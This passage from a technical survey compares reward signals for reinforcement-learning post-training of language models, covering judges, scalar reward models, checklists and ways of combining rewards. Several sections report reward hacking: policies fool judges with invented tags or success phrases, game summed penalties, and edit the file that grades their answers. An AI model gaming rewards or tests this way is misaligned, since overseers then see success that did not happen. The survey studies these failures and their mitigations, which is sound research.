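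*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) uses a much larger model and tests it in training. Its decision model, built on Qwen3.8-27B, has 26 billion parameters. It reads a problem, a response and a question with named options, such as whether the final answer is correct or incorrect. A small trained output layer turns the hidden state at the last token into a probability for each option. Like a scalar reward model, it generates no text, but a developer can change what it assesses by rewording the question.

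Two corrections turn this probability into a reward. The model answers with the options in both orders, and the program averages the results to cancel any preference for one position. The program then adjusts the average p to match how often such answers are really correct:

reward = σ(a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b)

where σ is the logistic function. The researchers fitted a and b to 1,024 labelled answers to mathematics problems by four other models, which gave a = 1.036 and b = −0.556, and then left them fixed. If the model gives "correct" a probability of 0.84 in one order and 0.76 in the other, the average is 0.80 and the reward is 0.71. The aim is calibration, meaning that about 71% of the answers with this reward should be right.

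Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on 5,584 mathematics problems with four different rewards. Because they used Dr. GRPO, small differences in probability produced small updates. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500.

| Reward | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Same base model, ordinary token probabilities | 75.5% |
| Calibrated decision model | 76.8% |
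| Answer key | 76.9% |

The decision model had no access to the reference answers, but the policy trained with it did as well as the one trained on them, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.8 to +1.5 points for the difference. A control run with random rewards, which many studies of Qwen models lack, shows that training alone explains little of the gain. The decision model's 1.3-point lead over ordinary token probabilities could be noise. Those probabilities came from an equally large model and had the same two corrections, so the experiment supports using a strong model without critiques more clearly than it supports the special output layer.

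The output layer did give better probabilities. Across the 25,600 responses that each policy wrote in training, the average gap between probability and accuracy was 7.4 points with the decision model and 14.1 with ordinary token probabilities. When only one answer in a group of eight was right, the decision model ranked it first 59% of the time, compared with 52% for token probabilities. The decision model's average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so there was no sign of reward hacking, although the test was short.

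Calibration was worse on harder problems. The researchers also trained on 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed, where a checker often gives all eight answers zero. For this run, the decision model estimated which step contained the first error, and a partly correct solution earned extra credit:

reward = r + (1 − r) × 0.5 × progress

Here r is the calibrated probability that the answer is right, and progress is the expected share of steps before the first error. A ten-step solution that goes wrong at step seven has a progress of 0.6, so with r = 0.2 its reward is 0.44. The average r was 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were right. After 50 steps of training, the policy scored 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% for one trained with the answer key. Adding credit for progress to the answer-key reward gave 75.7%, but the difference from 75.3% is too small to establish a benefit.

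The decision model was also overconfident about code. Of the programs it rated above 0.9 before calibration, only 74% were correct, presumably because a model that reads a program without running it misses some bugs. Refitting a and b on 100 labelled programs reduced the average gap from 14.2 points to 9.0.

The method's compute use is closer to a judge's than to a small scalar model's. Scoring took 146 seconds of each 340-second step, or 43%, on a separate GPU. By the formula, reading a 2,000-token response twice takes 2.1 × 10¹⁴ operations, about 6.5 times as many as an 8B scalar model needs and slightly more than a 32B judge needs to write one critique. The method avoids the delay from writing but still needs the compute of a large model. On the hard problems, asking about progress as well as correctness lengthened each step to 13.5 minutes, compared with 4 minutes with the answer key.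 Agnihotri and Kapoor had not optimised the scoring, and using one option order or overlapping scoring with generation would shorten each step.

The experiment included only one run per reward, all on one small policy and in mathematics. It didn't include a policy trained with a scalar reward model. On fixed tests, the 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 was worse than the decision model at judging whether a single answer was correct (67% to 74%), but better on the preference pairs of RM-Bench (95% to 89%).

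### Checklists against scalar models

Researchers can isolate what a reward signal contributes by changing only the reward and keeping the policy, prompts and training method fixed. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and real user requests. The policy generated two responses to each request, the reward signal determined which was better, and the policy was then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a direct alignment method. The signal scored each response only once, before training, so the policy had much less chance to exploit it than in online reinforcement learning.

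The checklist for each request listed yes-or-no requirements. Qwen2.5-72B scored the response on each requirement 25 times, from 0 to 100, and a program averaged the scores. Where code could check a requirement exactly, the program averaged the code's result with the judge's score. The table compares this method with two scalar models and two other ways of using the same 72B judge. IFEval tests precise instructions, mostly about format, and InFoBench tests more open-ended ones.

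| Signal that ranked the responses | IFEval, strict | IFEval, lenient | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.5 | 75.0 | 78.1 |
| Scalar, Skywork 27B | 68.0 | 75.8 | 82.0 |
| Scalar, ArmoRM 8B | 70.2 | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| 72B judge, overall score | 68.9 | 73.0 | 76.1 |
| 72B judge, four fixed qualities | 69.1 | 71.5 | 80.0 |
| 72B judge and programs, checklist | 72.6 | 77.3 | 84.1 |

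The checklist was the only signal that did not lower any of these scores. The judge's overall score also averaged 25 samples from the same model but did worse than both scalar models on InFoBench, so a large judge is not enough by itself. But the checklist beat ArmoRM on InFoBench by only 0.6 points.

The study didn't match the amount of compute used for each reward. A single forward pass of the 72B judge takes 9 times as many operations as a score from ArmoRM, and the checklist needs a judgement for every requirement. The paper calls the judge its computational bottleneck. The title is also too broad, because the policy trained with Skywork's scalar model did much better than the checklist-trained policy on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat.

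*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to a judge that looks for differences between two responses and marks each as material or immaterial. The judge turns the material differences into criteria, assesses both responses on them and picks a winner. In training, it receives a reward only if it picks the right winner, and the reward's size depends on how well its reasons match verified ones. Training on the winner alone raised the share of right verdicts with unsupported reasons from 11.5% to 21.6%, while the full reward lowered it to 5.1%.

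They then used the judge to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the checklist study's configuration. Language models grade both tests in the table, and AlpacaEval corrects for length.

| Signal that ranked the responses | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Scalar, Skywork | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| Checklist | 54.6 | 37.1 |
| *RIGHTDIFF* judge, 4B | 53.8 | 41.6 |
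| *RIGHTDIFF* judge, 8B | 56.4 | 42.5 |

The 8B judge leads the scalar model by about one point on each test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that writing out the judgement takes extra compute, and they didn't match compute between the two models, but the judge may have used less. If the scalar model was the 27B version from the checklist study, it needed 2.2 × 10¹⁴ operations to compare two 2,000-token responses. The 8B judge would need less than half of that, even if it wrote a 2,000-token judgement.

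Both studies used a Skywork model from 2024, which is easily misled by style. Neither included its much better successor, Skywork-Reward-V2. The results therefore show that a good judge can beat an outdated scalar model, which is a weaker claim than the one in the checklist paper's title.

### All three signals on the same tasks

*RLLM*, by Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, is the most informative of the three studies because it includes the newer Skywork model and uses online reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers a program can easily check, and separately on 3,000 whose answers are expressions that a program struggles to compare. The table gives average accuracy on five competition benchmarks, which was 35.2% before training.

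| Reward | Sees reference answer | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | No | 37.3 | 36.0 |
| Scalar, AceMath 7B | No | – | 36.1 |
| Judge, Llama 3.1 8B | No | – | 35.7 |
| Judge, Qwen3-1.7B | No | – | 38.8 |
| Judge, Qwen3-32B | No | – | 41.9 |
| Judge, Qwen3-32B with extra training | No | 41.2 | 43.4 |
| Rules, Math-Verify | Yes | 39.6 | 35.7 |
| Judge, Qwen3-1.7B | Yes | – | 40.7 |
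| Judge, Qwen3-32B with extra training | Yes | 40.9 | 43.2 |

On easy-to-check problems, the rules cost almost nothing to run and came within 1.3 points of the best judge that saw the reference answers. On the other problems, the rules barely helped and the judges did much better.

Whitehouse and colleagues didn't match reward compute either, and their best judge uses about six times as many operations per score as the Skywork model. But their 1.7B judge also trained a better policy than either scalar model in the table. With a 1,000-token critique, it uses about a third as many operations per score as the 8B scalar model, and it would use fewer even with a 4,000-token critique. The scalar model would still return a score sooner.

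The advantage may come more from Qwen3's mathematical ability than from the written critique. Skywork-Reward-V2 is built on Llama 3.1 8B, and the policy trained with it scored about the same as the one trained with Llama 3.1 8B as a judge. Testing a scalar model built on Qwen3 would help separate the two explanations, but the study didn't include one.

With a larger policy, Qwen3-8B, training with two scalar reward models of 7 and 8 billion parameters lowered the average score from 57.7% to 55.9% and 55.0%. Using the policy's own starting model as the judge raised it to 61.8% and took roughly 1.5 times as many operations as a scalar model of the same size. The specially trained 32B judge reached 62.3%, only 0.5 points higher with four times as many parameters.

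That special training also has to use the policy's own answers. The researchers had Qwen3-1.7B answer difficult problems, labelled the answers with GPT-OSS-120B and trained the 32B judge on 18,774 of them. This raised the judge's accuracy on such answers by 11 points and the policy's average score by 1.5 points. Judges trained on other models' answers produced slightly worse policies than the judge with no extra training.

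For open-ended requests, Qwen3-1.7B judged its own responses, and the scalar models came closer. The last column gives estimated operations per rollout, using the formula above with 2,000-token responses and 1,000-token critiques.

| Reward | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Relative operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 | – |
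| Scalar, Athene 8B | 38.0 | 4.3 | 15.8 | 1 |
| Scalar, Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 43.0 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 1 |
| 1.7B judge, one response at a time | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 | 0.3 |
| 1.7B judge, all pairs in both orders | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 | 3.7 |

The judge beat the Skywork model on all three tests only when it compared every pair of rollouts, which takes nearly four times as many operations. When it scored one response at a time, it did worse than the Skywork model on two of them. Language models also graded these tests, so some of the differences may reflect preferences the models share.

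### One remedy for reward hacking, tested on all three signals

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to make training itself less likely to exploit a bad reward. They argue that exploits tend to be sharp peaks, where a slight change in the response causes a large change in the reward. A real improvement should survive slight changes. Their method therefore favours flat regions by subtracting a penalty from the usual objective:

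objective = expected reward − γ × ‖gradient‖²

The gradient measures how quickly the expected reward changes as the policy's weights change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To apply the penalty, the method shifts the weights slightly along the gradient, computes the gradient again and uses the difference. In one mathematics experiment, this lengthened the policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is little compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

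The table compares this penalty with the usual KL penalty and with no penalty. The chat figures are win rates against reference responses, and the others are accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. All the policies are Qwen2.5 models.

| Signal and policy | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model, chat, 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Rules, mathematics, 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
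| Rules, mathematics, 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| 1.5B judge, mathematics, 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| 1.5B judge, mathematics, 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The gradient penalty gave the best result with every signal. With rules, it stopped the policy from favoring the formatting bonus over correct answers. With the judge, it prevented a collapse in which the policy fooled the judge with extra brackets and invented tags.

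The mathematics rows also compare a rule with a judge on the same task. The rules trained better policies in every case, even though the judge saw the correct answer. Without a penalty, training with the judge lowered the 1.5B policy's score from 37.5% to 1.9%. With the gradient penalty, policies trained with the judge still scored 8 to 15 points below those trained with the rules. The judge is very small, and a larger one would probably do better. Ackermann and colleagues found that a weak judge with the gradient penalty could train as good a policy as a stronger judge without it, so better training can replace some of the compute spent on judging.

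The method is limited because the penalty might not steer the policy away from flaws where the reward stays the same as the response changes. For example, a verifier that accepts any response containing a certain word gives the same high reward whatever the rest of the response says. The experiments used policies of at most 3 billion parameters. In the chat experiment, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences and judged the results.

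### What "scalar where cheap" gets right

A scalar reward model reliably takes less time per score than a generative judge. The saving in operations is less certain because it depends on comparing models of similar size, and a small judge can need fewer operations than the scalar models developers use. "Scalar where cheap" is therefore misleading if it means that a scalar model always needs the least compute.

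The case for scalar models is strongest in open-ended chat, where Skywork-Reward-V2 performed comparably to a judge that scored one response at a time. In mathematics, even a 1.7B judge trained a better policy with fewer operations than a scalar model did, and an exact check, the fastest signal, is often available. A scalar model is still worth considering for a developer who needs many chat scores quickly, but it is worth comparing with a small judge before assuming it is more efficient. None of these studies compares a scalar model and a generative judge trained from the same base model with equal compute, so we can't tell from them how much of the judges' advantage comes from writing out an assessment.

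## Combining several signals on one response

Developers often score one response with several signals, as Moonshot AI does for Kimi K2.5, because each signal misses some aspect of quality. GRPO requires a single reward per response, so the developer must choose a formula to combine the scores. A bad formula can rank a wrong answer highest even when every individual score is accurate.

### Sums, gates and bounded bonuses

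Suppose response A to a mathematics problem is correct but terse, and a scalar reward model gives it a style score of 0.2. Response B is wrong but well explained, and its style score is 2.6. The table shows three ways to combine correctness (1 or 0) with style.

| Formula | A (correct) | B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum: correctness + 0.5 × style | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Gate: the same sum, but 0 if the answer is wrong | 1.1 | 0 |
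| Bounded bonus: correctness + 0.5 × σ(style) | 1.27 | 0.47 |

With the plain sum, the wrong answer, B, gets the higher reward. At a weight of 0.5, any style lead of more than 2 points outweighs correctness, and B leads by 2.4. Lowering the weight to 0.4 would put A ahead, 1.08 to 1.04, but only until the policy learned to write wrong answers with slightly higher style scores. Scores from a Bradley–Terry model have no upper limit, so no fixed weight is safe. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy on a scalar model's scores alone, using problems that are hard to check with rules, and the average score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps.

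A gate gives no credit unless the response passes the check, so B gets nothing however well it reads. But with a gate alone, a correct answer with a style score of −3 would get 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, less than the 0 a wrong answer gets.

The bounded bonus avoids this by first mapping the style score to between 0 and 1 with the logistic function σ. Every correct response then gets a reward above 1, and every wrong one gets less than 0.5. A developer can also combine the two methods, which gives A a reward of 1.27 and B a reward of 0.

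Bounding each term is not enough if the minor terms add up to as much as the main one. Zhu and colleagues trained their research agent on 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searching. A report with perfect format, citations and searching but no useful content would score 0.5, the same as one that met the whole rubric and failed everything else.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a small search agent that exploited a reward made by adding several signals. The reward combined F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, with a bonus for using retrieved text and penalties for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. The agent learned to avoid the penalized searches but not to answer correctly. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, while the share of held-out answers that exactly matched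 the reference had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%.

Verma's remedy was a gate that opens gradually:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (bonus − penalties)

The factor F1 × σ(F1) is 0 for an answer with no overlap, 0.17 at an F1 of 0.3 and 0.73 for a perfect match. Verma reports that the hacking stopped, and recommends a smooth gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO doesn't need that because it uses only the reward's value. The benefit of a smooth gate is that nearly right answers still get some reward for good behaviour. But the gate also removes the penalties from wrong answers, so an agent that fails after fifty searches gets the same reward as one that fails after two.

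### When every response fails

On a hard problem, all the responses in a group may be wrong. A gate then gives every response zero, so the policy learns nothing, as with the verifier alone. A bounded bonus still separates the responses. If A were wrong too, it would earn 0.27 and B 0.47, and in a group of two GRPO would scale this small gap to advantages of −1 and +1. The update would favour B as strongly as if B had been right.

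This helps only if the learned score measures how close a wrong answer is to being right. If it rewards sound partial reasoning, it could help the policy reach its first correct answer. A score for style would teach the policy to improve the style of its wrong answers. Verma suggests keeping the gate and getting the policy to produce some correct answers first, by training it on examples, giving partial credit or starting with easier problems.

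### Keeping learned scores inside bands

HERO, the method that Tao and colleagues propose, uses the learned score only to rank responses that the verifier treats alike. It splits the group into accepted and rejected responses. Within each set, it rescales the learned scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. Calling the rescaled score s, the rewards are

rejected: −α + 2αs

accepted: 1 − β + 2βs

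With α = β = 0.05, the setting for easily checked problems, rejected responses receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so no learned score can lift a rejected response above an accepted one. Suppose the group also contains C, which is correct with a style score of 1.4, and D, which is wrong with a score of −0.4. The rewards are then 1.05 for C, 0.95 for A, 0.05 for B and −0.05 for D.

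The bands have no effect when all the responses fail. If the verifier rejected all four, their rewards would range from −0.05 to 0.05, but dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the effect of that narrow range. The advantages would be +1.43 for B, +0.39 for C, −0.65 for A and −1.17 for D, the same as the learned scores would produce without a verifier. So on problems hard enough that every response fails, the learned score alone determines the advantages in standard GRPO with HERO.

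Tao and colleagues tested HERO with AceMath 7B, a scalar model specialised in mathematics, so its scores reflect correctness more than style. In groups with both accepted and rejected responses, it ranked a random accepted response above a random rejected one 79% of the time on average. The team first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on its own correct answers, then trained it with each reward on 2,000 problems. The table shows average accuracy on four test sets that rules can grade and two that GPT-4o graded.

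| Reward | Trained on easy-to-check: rule-graded tests | Trained on easy-to-check: GPT-4o-graded tests | Trained on hard-to-check: rule-graded tests | Trained on hard-to-check: GPT-4o-graded tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 48.2 | 47.1 | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Scalar model | 56.4 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Rules | 58.3 | 57.1 | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Judge, Qwen2.5 7B | 58.1 | 62.5 | 55.6 | 54.5 |
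| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 | 56.8 | 56.5 |

HERO did best in every column, but its lead was much smaller on hard-to-check training problems. Tao and colleagues had chosen these problems because the checker rejected the answers to them, so many groups probably contained only rejected responses. In such groups HERO behaves like the scalar model, which is risky to use on these problems. In a separate analysis, when a model was trained on such problems with the scalar model's scores alone, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero by step 150, while the reward kept rising.

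Most of HERO's gain came from ranking rejected responses. With bands for rejected responses only and a flat reward of 1 for accepted ones, the policy trained on easy-to-check problems scored 61.4 on the rule-graded tests, compared with 62.0 for the full method. One reason may be that the rejected set contains right answers in unusual forms. On 750 responses to problems chosen for being hard to verify, one checker accepted no wrong answers but recognised only 68% of right ones. The scalar model, with a low threshold, recognised 92% of right answers but also accepted 46% of wrong ones. That is far too lenient for a verifier, but its scores can still help rank responses. HERO can't fully correct the checker's mistake when it rejects a right answer, though. If B were really correct, it would still have a negative advantage whenever other responses in the group passed.

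Plain weighted sums of the same two signals did little better than the rules alone. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the rules, the policy scored between 55.9 and 58.7 on the rule-graded tests. On HardVerify-Math, one of the GPT-4o-graded sets, the sums scored 60.2 to 61.4, compared with 61.0 for rules alone and 73.2 for HERO. HERO's lead there may not be typical, because the set has only 250 questions. On the same set, a weaker 8-billion-parameter policy, also trained on easy-to-check problems, scored 28.4 with HERO and 31.6 with rules alone.

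HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a weight, which is higher when the learned scores disagree more. Adding the weights raised the rule-graded average from 60.8 to 62.0. But standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so multiplying them all by the same number leaves the advantages unchanged. The weights can therefore have an effect only if the training code applies them to the advantages or skips that division. Using a larger scalar model, AceMath 72B, didn't clearly help, with scores of 62.8 on the rule-graded tests and 71.4 on HardVerify-Math.

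### Normalising each reward separately

One problem with adding rewards before GRPO normalises them is that the signal that varies most within the group dominates the advantage, as *Decomposer* (2026), a study on turning written music into programs, points out. In the group of four above, correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5 and style has one of 1.15, so even at half weight style varies slightly more than correctness.

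The other problem is that different combinations of rewards can produce the same advantages. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail rewards and two rollouts. If the first rollout fails both checks and the second passes one, their totals are 0 and 1, and GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1. If the second passes both instead, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are still −1 and +1. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that passing both checks should produce a stronger update than passing one.

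Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), changes the order of the steps:

1. For each reward, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by that reward's weight and add them up.
3. Normalise the totals across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

In the example, passing one check now gives ±1 after the second step, and passing both gives ±2. The third step preserves this difference because it rescales all prompts together. The table shows the results of the three methods for the group of four, with weights of 1 for correctness and 0.5 for style. It omits GDPO's last step.

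| Response | Correct | Style | Plain sum | HERO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.2 | +0.18 | +0.90 | +0.67 |
| B | No | 2.6 | +0.46 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| C | Yes | 1.4 | +1.02 | +1.09 | +1.20 |
| D | No | −0.4 | −1.65 | −1.09 | −1.59 |

The plain sum reinforces the wrong answer B more than the correct answer A. GDPO reverses this, because a reward with half the weight now has half the influence. But it doesn't guarantee that correct answers are reinforced more, since with equal weights B would get +0.43 and A +0.35. When every answer is wrong, correctness contributes nothing, so style alone determines the update.

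GDPO doesn't recover every lost distinction either. Suppose two of three rollouts earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives no training signal. With equal weights, GDPO gives none either, because the two sets of normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel out, although Liu and colleagues present this as a case that GDPO handles.

GDPO still did better in their experiments. They trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. For the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's advantage was 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in format.

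Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, left the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 0% correct formatting. The scale of the rewards may explain this, since the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. In standard GRPO, the division amplifies format differences when the correctness scores in a group are tied.

Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for responses of at most 4,000 tokens. Staying short was much easier to learn than answering correctly. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to a 7-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues then gated the length reward so that only correct answers could earn it. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter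 model's results on AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Reward and method | Accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Correctness + length, GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Correctness + length, GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Correctness + gated length, GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Correctness + gated length, GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GDPO beat GRPO with both rewards, but only the gated version was more accurate than the untrained model. Gating and separate normalisation therefore solve different problems, and a developer may need both. The AIME set is small, and differences on four other mathematics benchmarks were mostly smaller. In coding, with a third reward for programs that run without errors, training with GDPO led to about as many passed tests as GRPO, but fewer errors and overlong responses.

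*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) has since used GDPO to train a search agent. Verma tried a similar method on another search agent, but none of four variants beat the gated reward. Verma attributes this to strong correlations among the five signals. A simpler explanation is that normalising five signals separately can leave correctness with only about a fifth of the influence. Two of the four runs crashed or ran out of memory, so these results are weak evidence against the approach.

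### A gate that works both ways

A gate protects against a bad style score only if the verifier is reliable. If the policy can cheat the verifier, the gate opens for cheating too. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, address this by multiplying the verifier's result by a score for how closely the response resembles human demonstrations:

reward = correctness × D

D is a discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the response. The discriminator is a second network, trained alongside the policy to tell the policy's responses from the demonstrations. If the policy develops a pattern that human writing lacks, the discriminator learns to recognise it and the reward for it falls, whereas a fixed scalar reward model would keep scoring it the same way.

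The multiplier must not be negative. Using log D, for example, would give every correct response a negative reward and every wrong one zero, so training would favor wrong responses.

Damani and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B to repair Python programs. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, similar to the result of training on the tests alone. The policy trained only on tests tended to rewrite whole programs, despite an instruction in the prompt not to. The policy trained with the discriminator made edits about as small as those of human programmers.

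In a second task, the policy solved arithmetic puzzles but could edit the file that tested its answers. Training on the test result alone led it to edit the file instead of solving the puzzle, and KL penalties at two strengths still left cheating above 96%. With the discriminator, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60% and cheating fell to 1%. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them contained cheating. Cheating increased briefly around step 30 but fell again, probably because it had become common enough for the discriminator to associate it with the policy.

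Adding the two scores worked as well as multiplying them for program repair, but not for the puzzles. Suppose the discriminator gives cheating a score near 0 and an honest failure 0.5, while the other score is 1 for cheating and 0 for the failure. Adding them gives cheating a reward of about 1 and the honest failure only 0.5, so the model is still rewarded more for cheating. If the scores are multiplied instead, both get about 0, and only an honest success gets a substantial reward.

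The third task was story writing, where a story counted as correct if a language model preferred it to a human one. This reward is verifiable only in a loose sense. A different judge, GPT-5.5, preferred the trained policy's stories to human ones 22% of the time, up from 2%. Training on the training judge alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

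The discriminator can rely on superficial differences such as length. It did so heavily when given full stories, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. Giving it short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead made training more stable. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that instability remains a problem, and the method also needs a good supply of demonstrations.

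### Mixing rubrics, overall scores and code

Open-ended tasks often have no correctness check that could serve as a gate, so developers usually average several partial signals. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combine three. GPT-5 writes a rubric for each prompt before training, and a judge scores the response on each criterion. The same judge also gives the response an overall score. A third score is the share of explicit constraints, such as word limits, that the response meets according to code. All three run from 0 to 1, and the reward is

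(rubric + code + α × overall) / (2 + α)

If the prompt has no constraints that code can check, the code term drops out and the divisor becomes 1 + α. α falls steadily during training, so the overall score matters less as the policy improves.

Weng and colleagues tested each part separately, on RewardBench 2 and in training a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek policy. They used the same prompts and settings for each reward, with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the judge.

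| Reward | RewardBench 2 | IFEval after training | WritingBench after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Scalar, Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 84.1 | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall score | 80.0 | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric | 77.0 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric + overall score | 84.7 | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric + overall score + code | 85.1 | 69.2 | 59.3 |

Combining the rubric, the overall score and code gave the best result in every column, but RewardBench 2 scores did not reliably predict which parts would matter in training. Adding the overall score to the rubric raised the RewardBench 2 score by 7.7 points but improved the trained policy by only 1.0 point on IFEval and 0.5 on WritingBench. Adding code raised the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.4 points but improved IFEval by 3.5. IFEval mostly tests constraints that code can check, so it favours this addition. In writing,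 the scalar model came within 0.6 points of the full mixture and needed only one pass per response.

Like a weighted rubric, this average lets strong scores make up for a serious failure. A response that meets the whole rubric and gets full marks overall, but breaks its only checkable constraint, still earns 0.67 when α is 1. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their formula has no way to handle severe disagreement between the signals.

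Rule-based checks play a smaller part in Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report on models that simulate software environments, for example by predicting what a terminal would display after a command. A judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factuality and consistency, and the average is multiplied by 5 to give a score from 5 to 25. For some of the data, a program also checks the prediction and returns 0 or 25. Qwen Team weight the judge's score and the program's score in a ratio of 9 to 1.

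If that ratio sets the weights within each reward, passing the check adds only 2.5 points. A prediction that fails the check but scores 20 from the judge would get a reward of 18, while one that passes but scores 16 would get 16.9. The rule would then be a small correction to the judge's score, and a policy could still gain more by raising its judge score than by passing the check.

The policy learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully" into its predictions to get a better score from the judge. Qwen Team used a rule-based check, told the judge to require exact matches for predictable content, and removed the policy's reasoning before judging. They credit the rule with limiting reward hacking, but its separate contribution is unclear because they used all three remedies.

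They also tried two simpler judge-based rewards. In one, the judge chose which prediction was closer to the real output, the current policy's or the initial policy's. Training improved slowly, because the reward was only 0 or 1 and the judge's choices were unstable when both predictions were plausible. In the other, the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. Training barely improved, because the judge often rejected predictions that were almost identical to the real output.

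## How published models divide signals among tasks and training stages

A general-purpose model trains on tasks as different as solving mathematics problems, fixing broken programs and giving advice, and no single scorer suits them all. Developers therefore have to decide which signal to use for each kind of prompt and when to use it in training. They can send each prompt to a scorer suited to its task within one reinforcement learning run, train in successive stages with different signals, or train a specialist for each domain and merge the specialists afterwards. Many recipes combine these arrangements, which differ mainly in how they handle conflict between signals.

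### One joint run

When a single run trains on several tasks, each prompt carries a label that the training code uses to choose a scorer. In the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 (November 2025), for example, programs score responses to mathematics, code and precise instruction-following prompts, and a Qwen3-32B judge scores chat responses, using a reference answer where one exists.

GRPO compares rollouts only within a prompt and divides by the standard deviation of their rewards, so an answer matcher that gives 0 or 1 and a judge that scores out of ten don't need a common scale. Scale does matter if the algorithm skips that division, as Kimi K2.5's objective does. The same judge would then produce advantages ten times as large if it scored out of ten instead of out of one.

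Prompts can still conflict because they all update the same policy weights. An update that makes chat responses friendlier may also make proofs less careful. The balance depends on how many prompts of each kind produce an update, which can differ from the mix the developer chose. Suppose a batch has 192 mathematics prompts and 64 chat prompts. If 44% of the mathematics groups are unanimous, the share that Bay and Yearick gave for Big-Math, about 108 of them produce an update. A judge with fine-grained scores gives different scores to responses within nearly every chat group, so chat supplies about 37% of the groups that change the policy, although it makes up 25% of the prompts.

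A joint run has the advantage of training the policy on every task throughout. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Nano (December 2025) on all its verifiable tasks at once and reported steady gains on every benchmark. When the model was trained on only one kind of task, its other abilities often declined and did not recover. A later stage used a generative judge to improve chat.

### Successive stages

Training in stages lets a developer choose the signal and settings for one kind of task at a time and leave the most exploitable signal until last, when the policy has little time to exploit it. But a later stage may not reward what the model learned in an earlier one.

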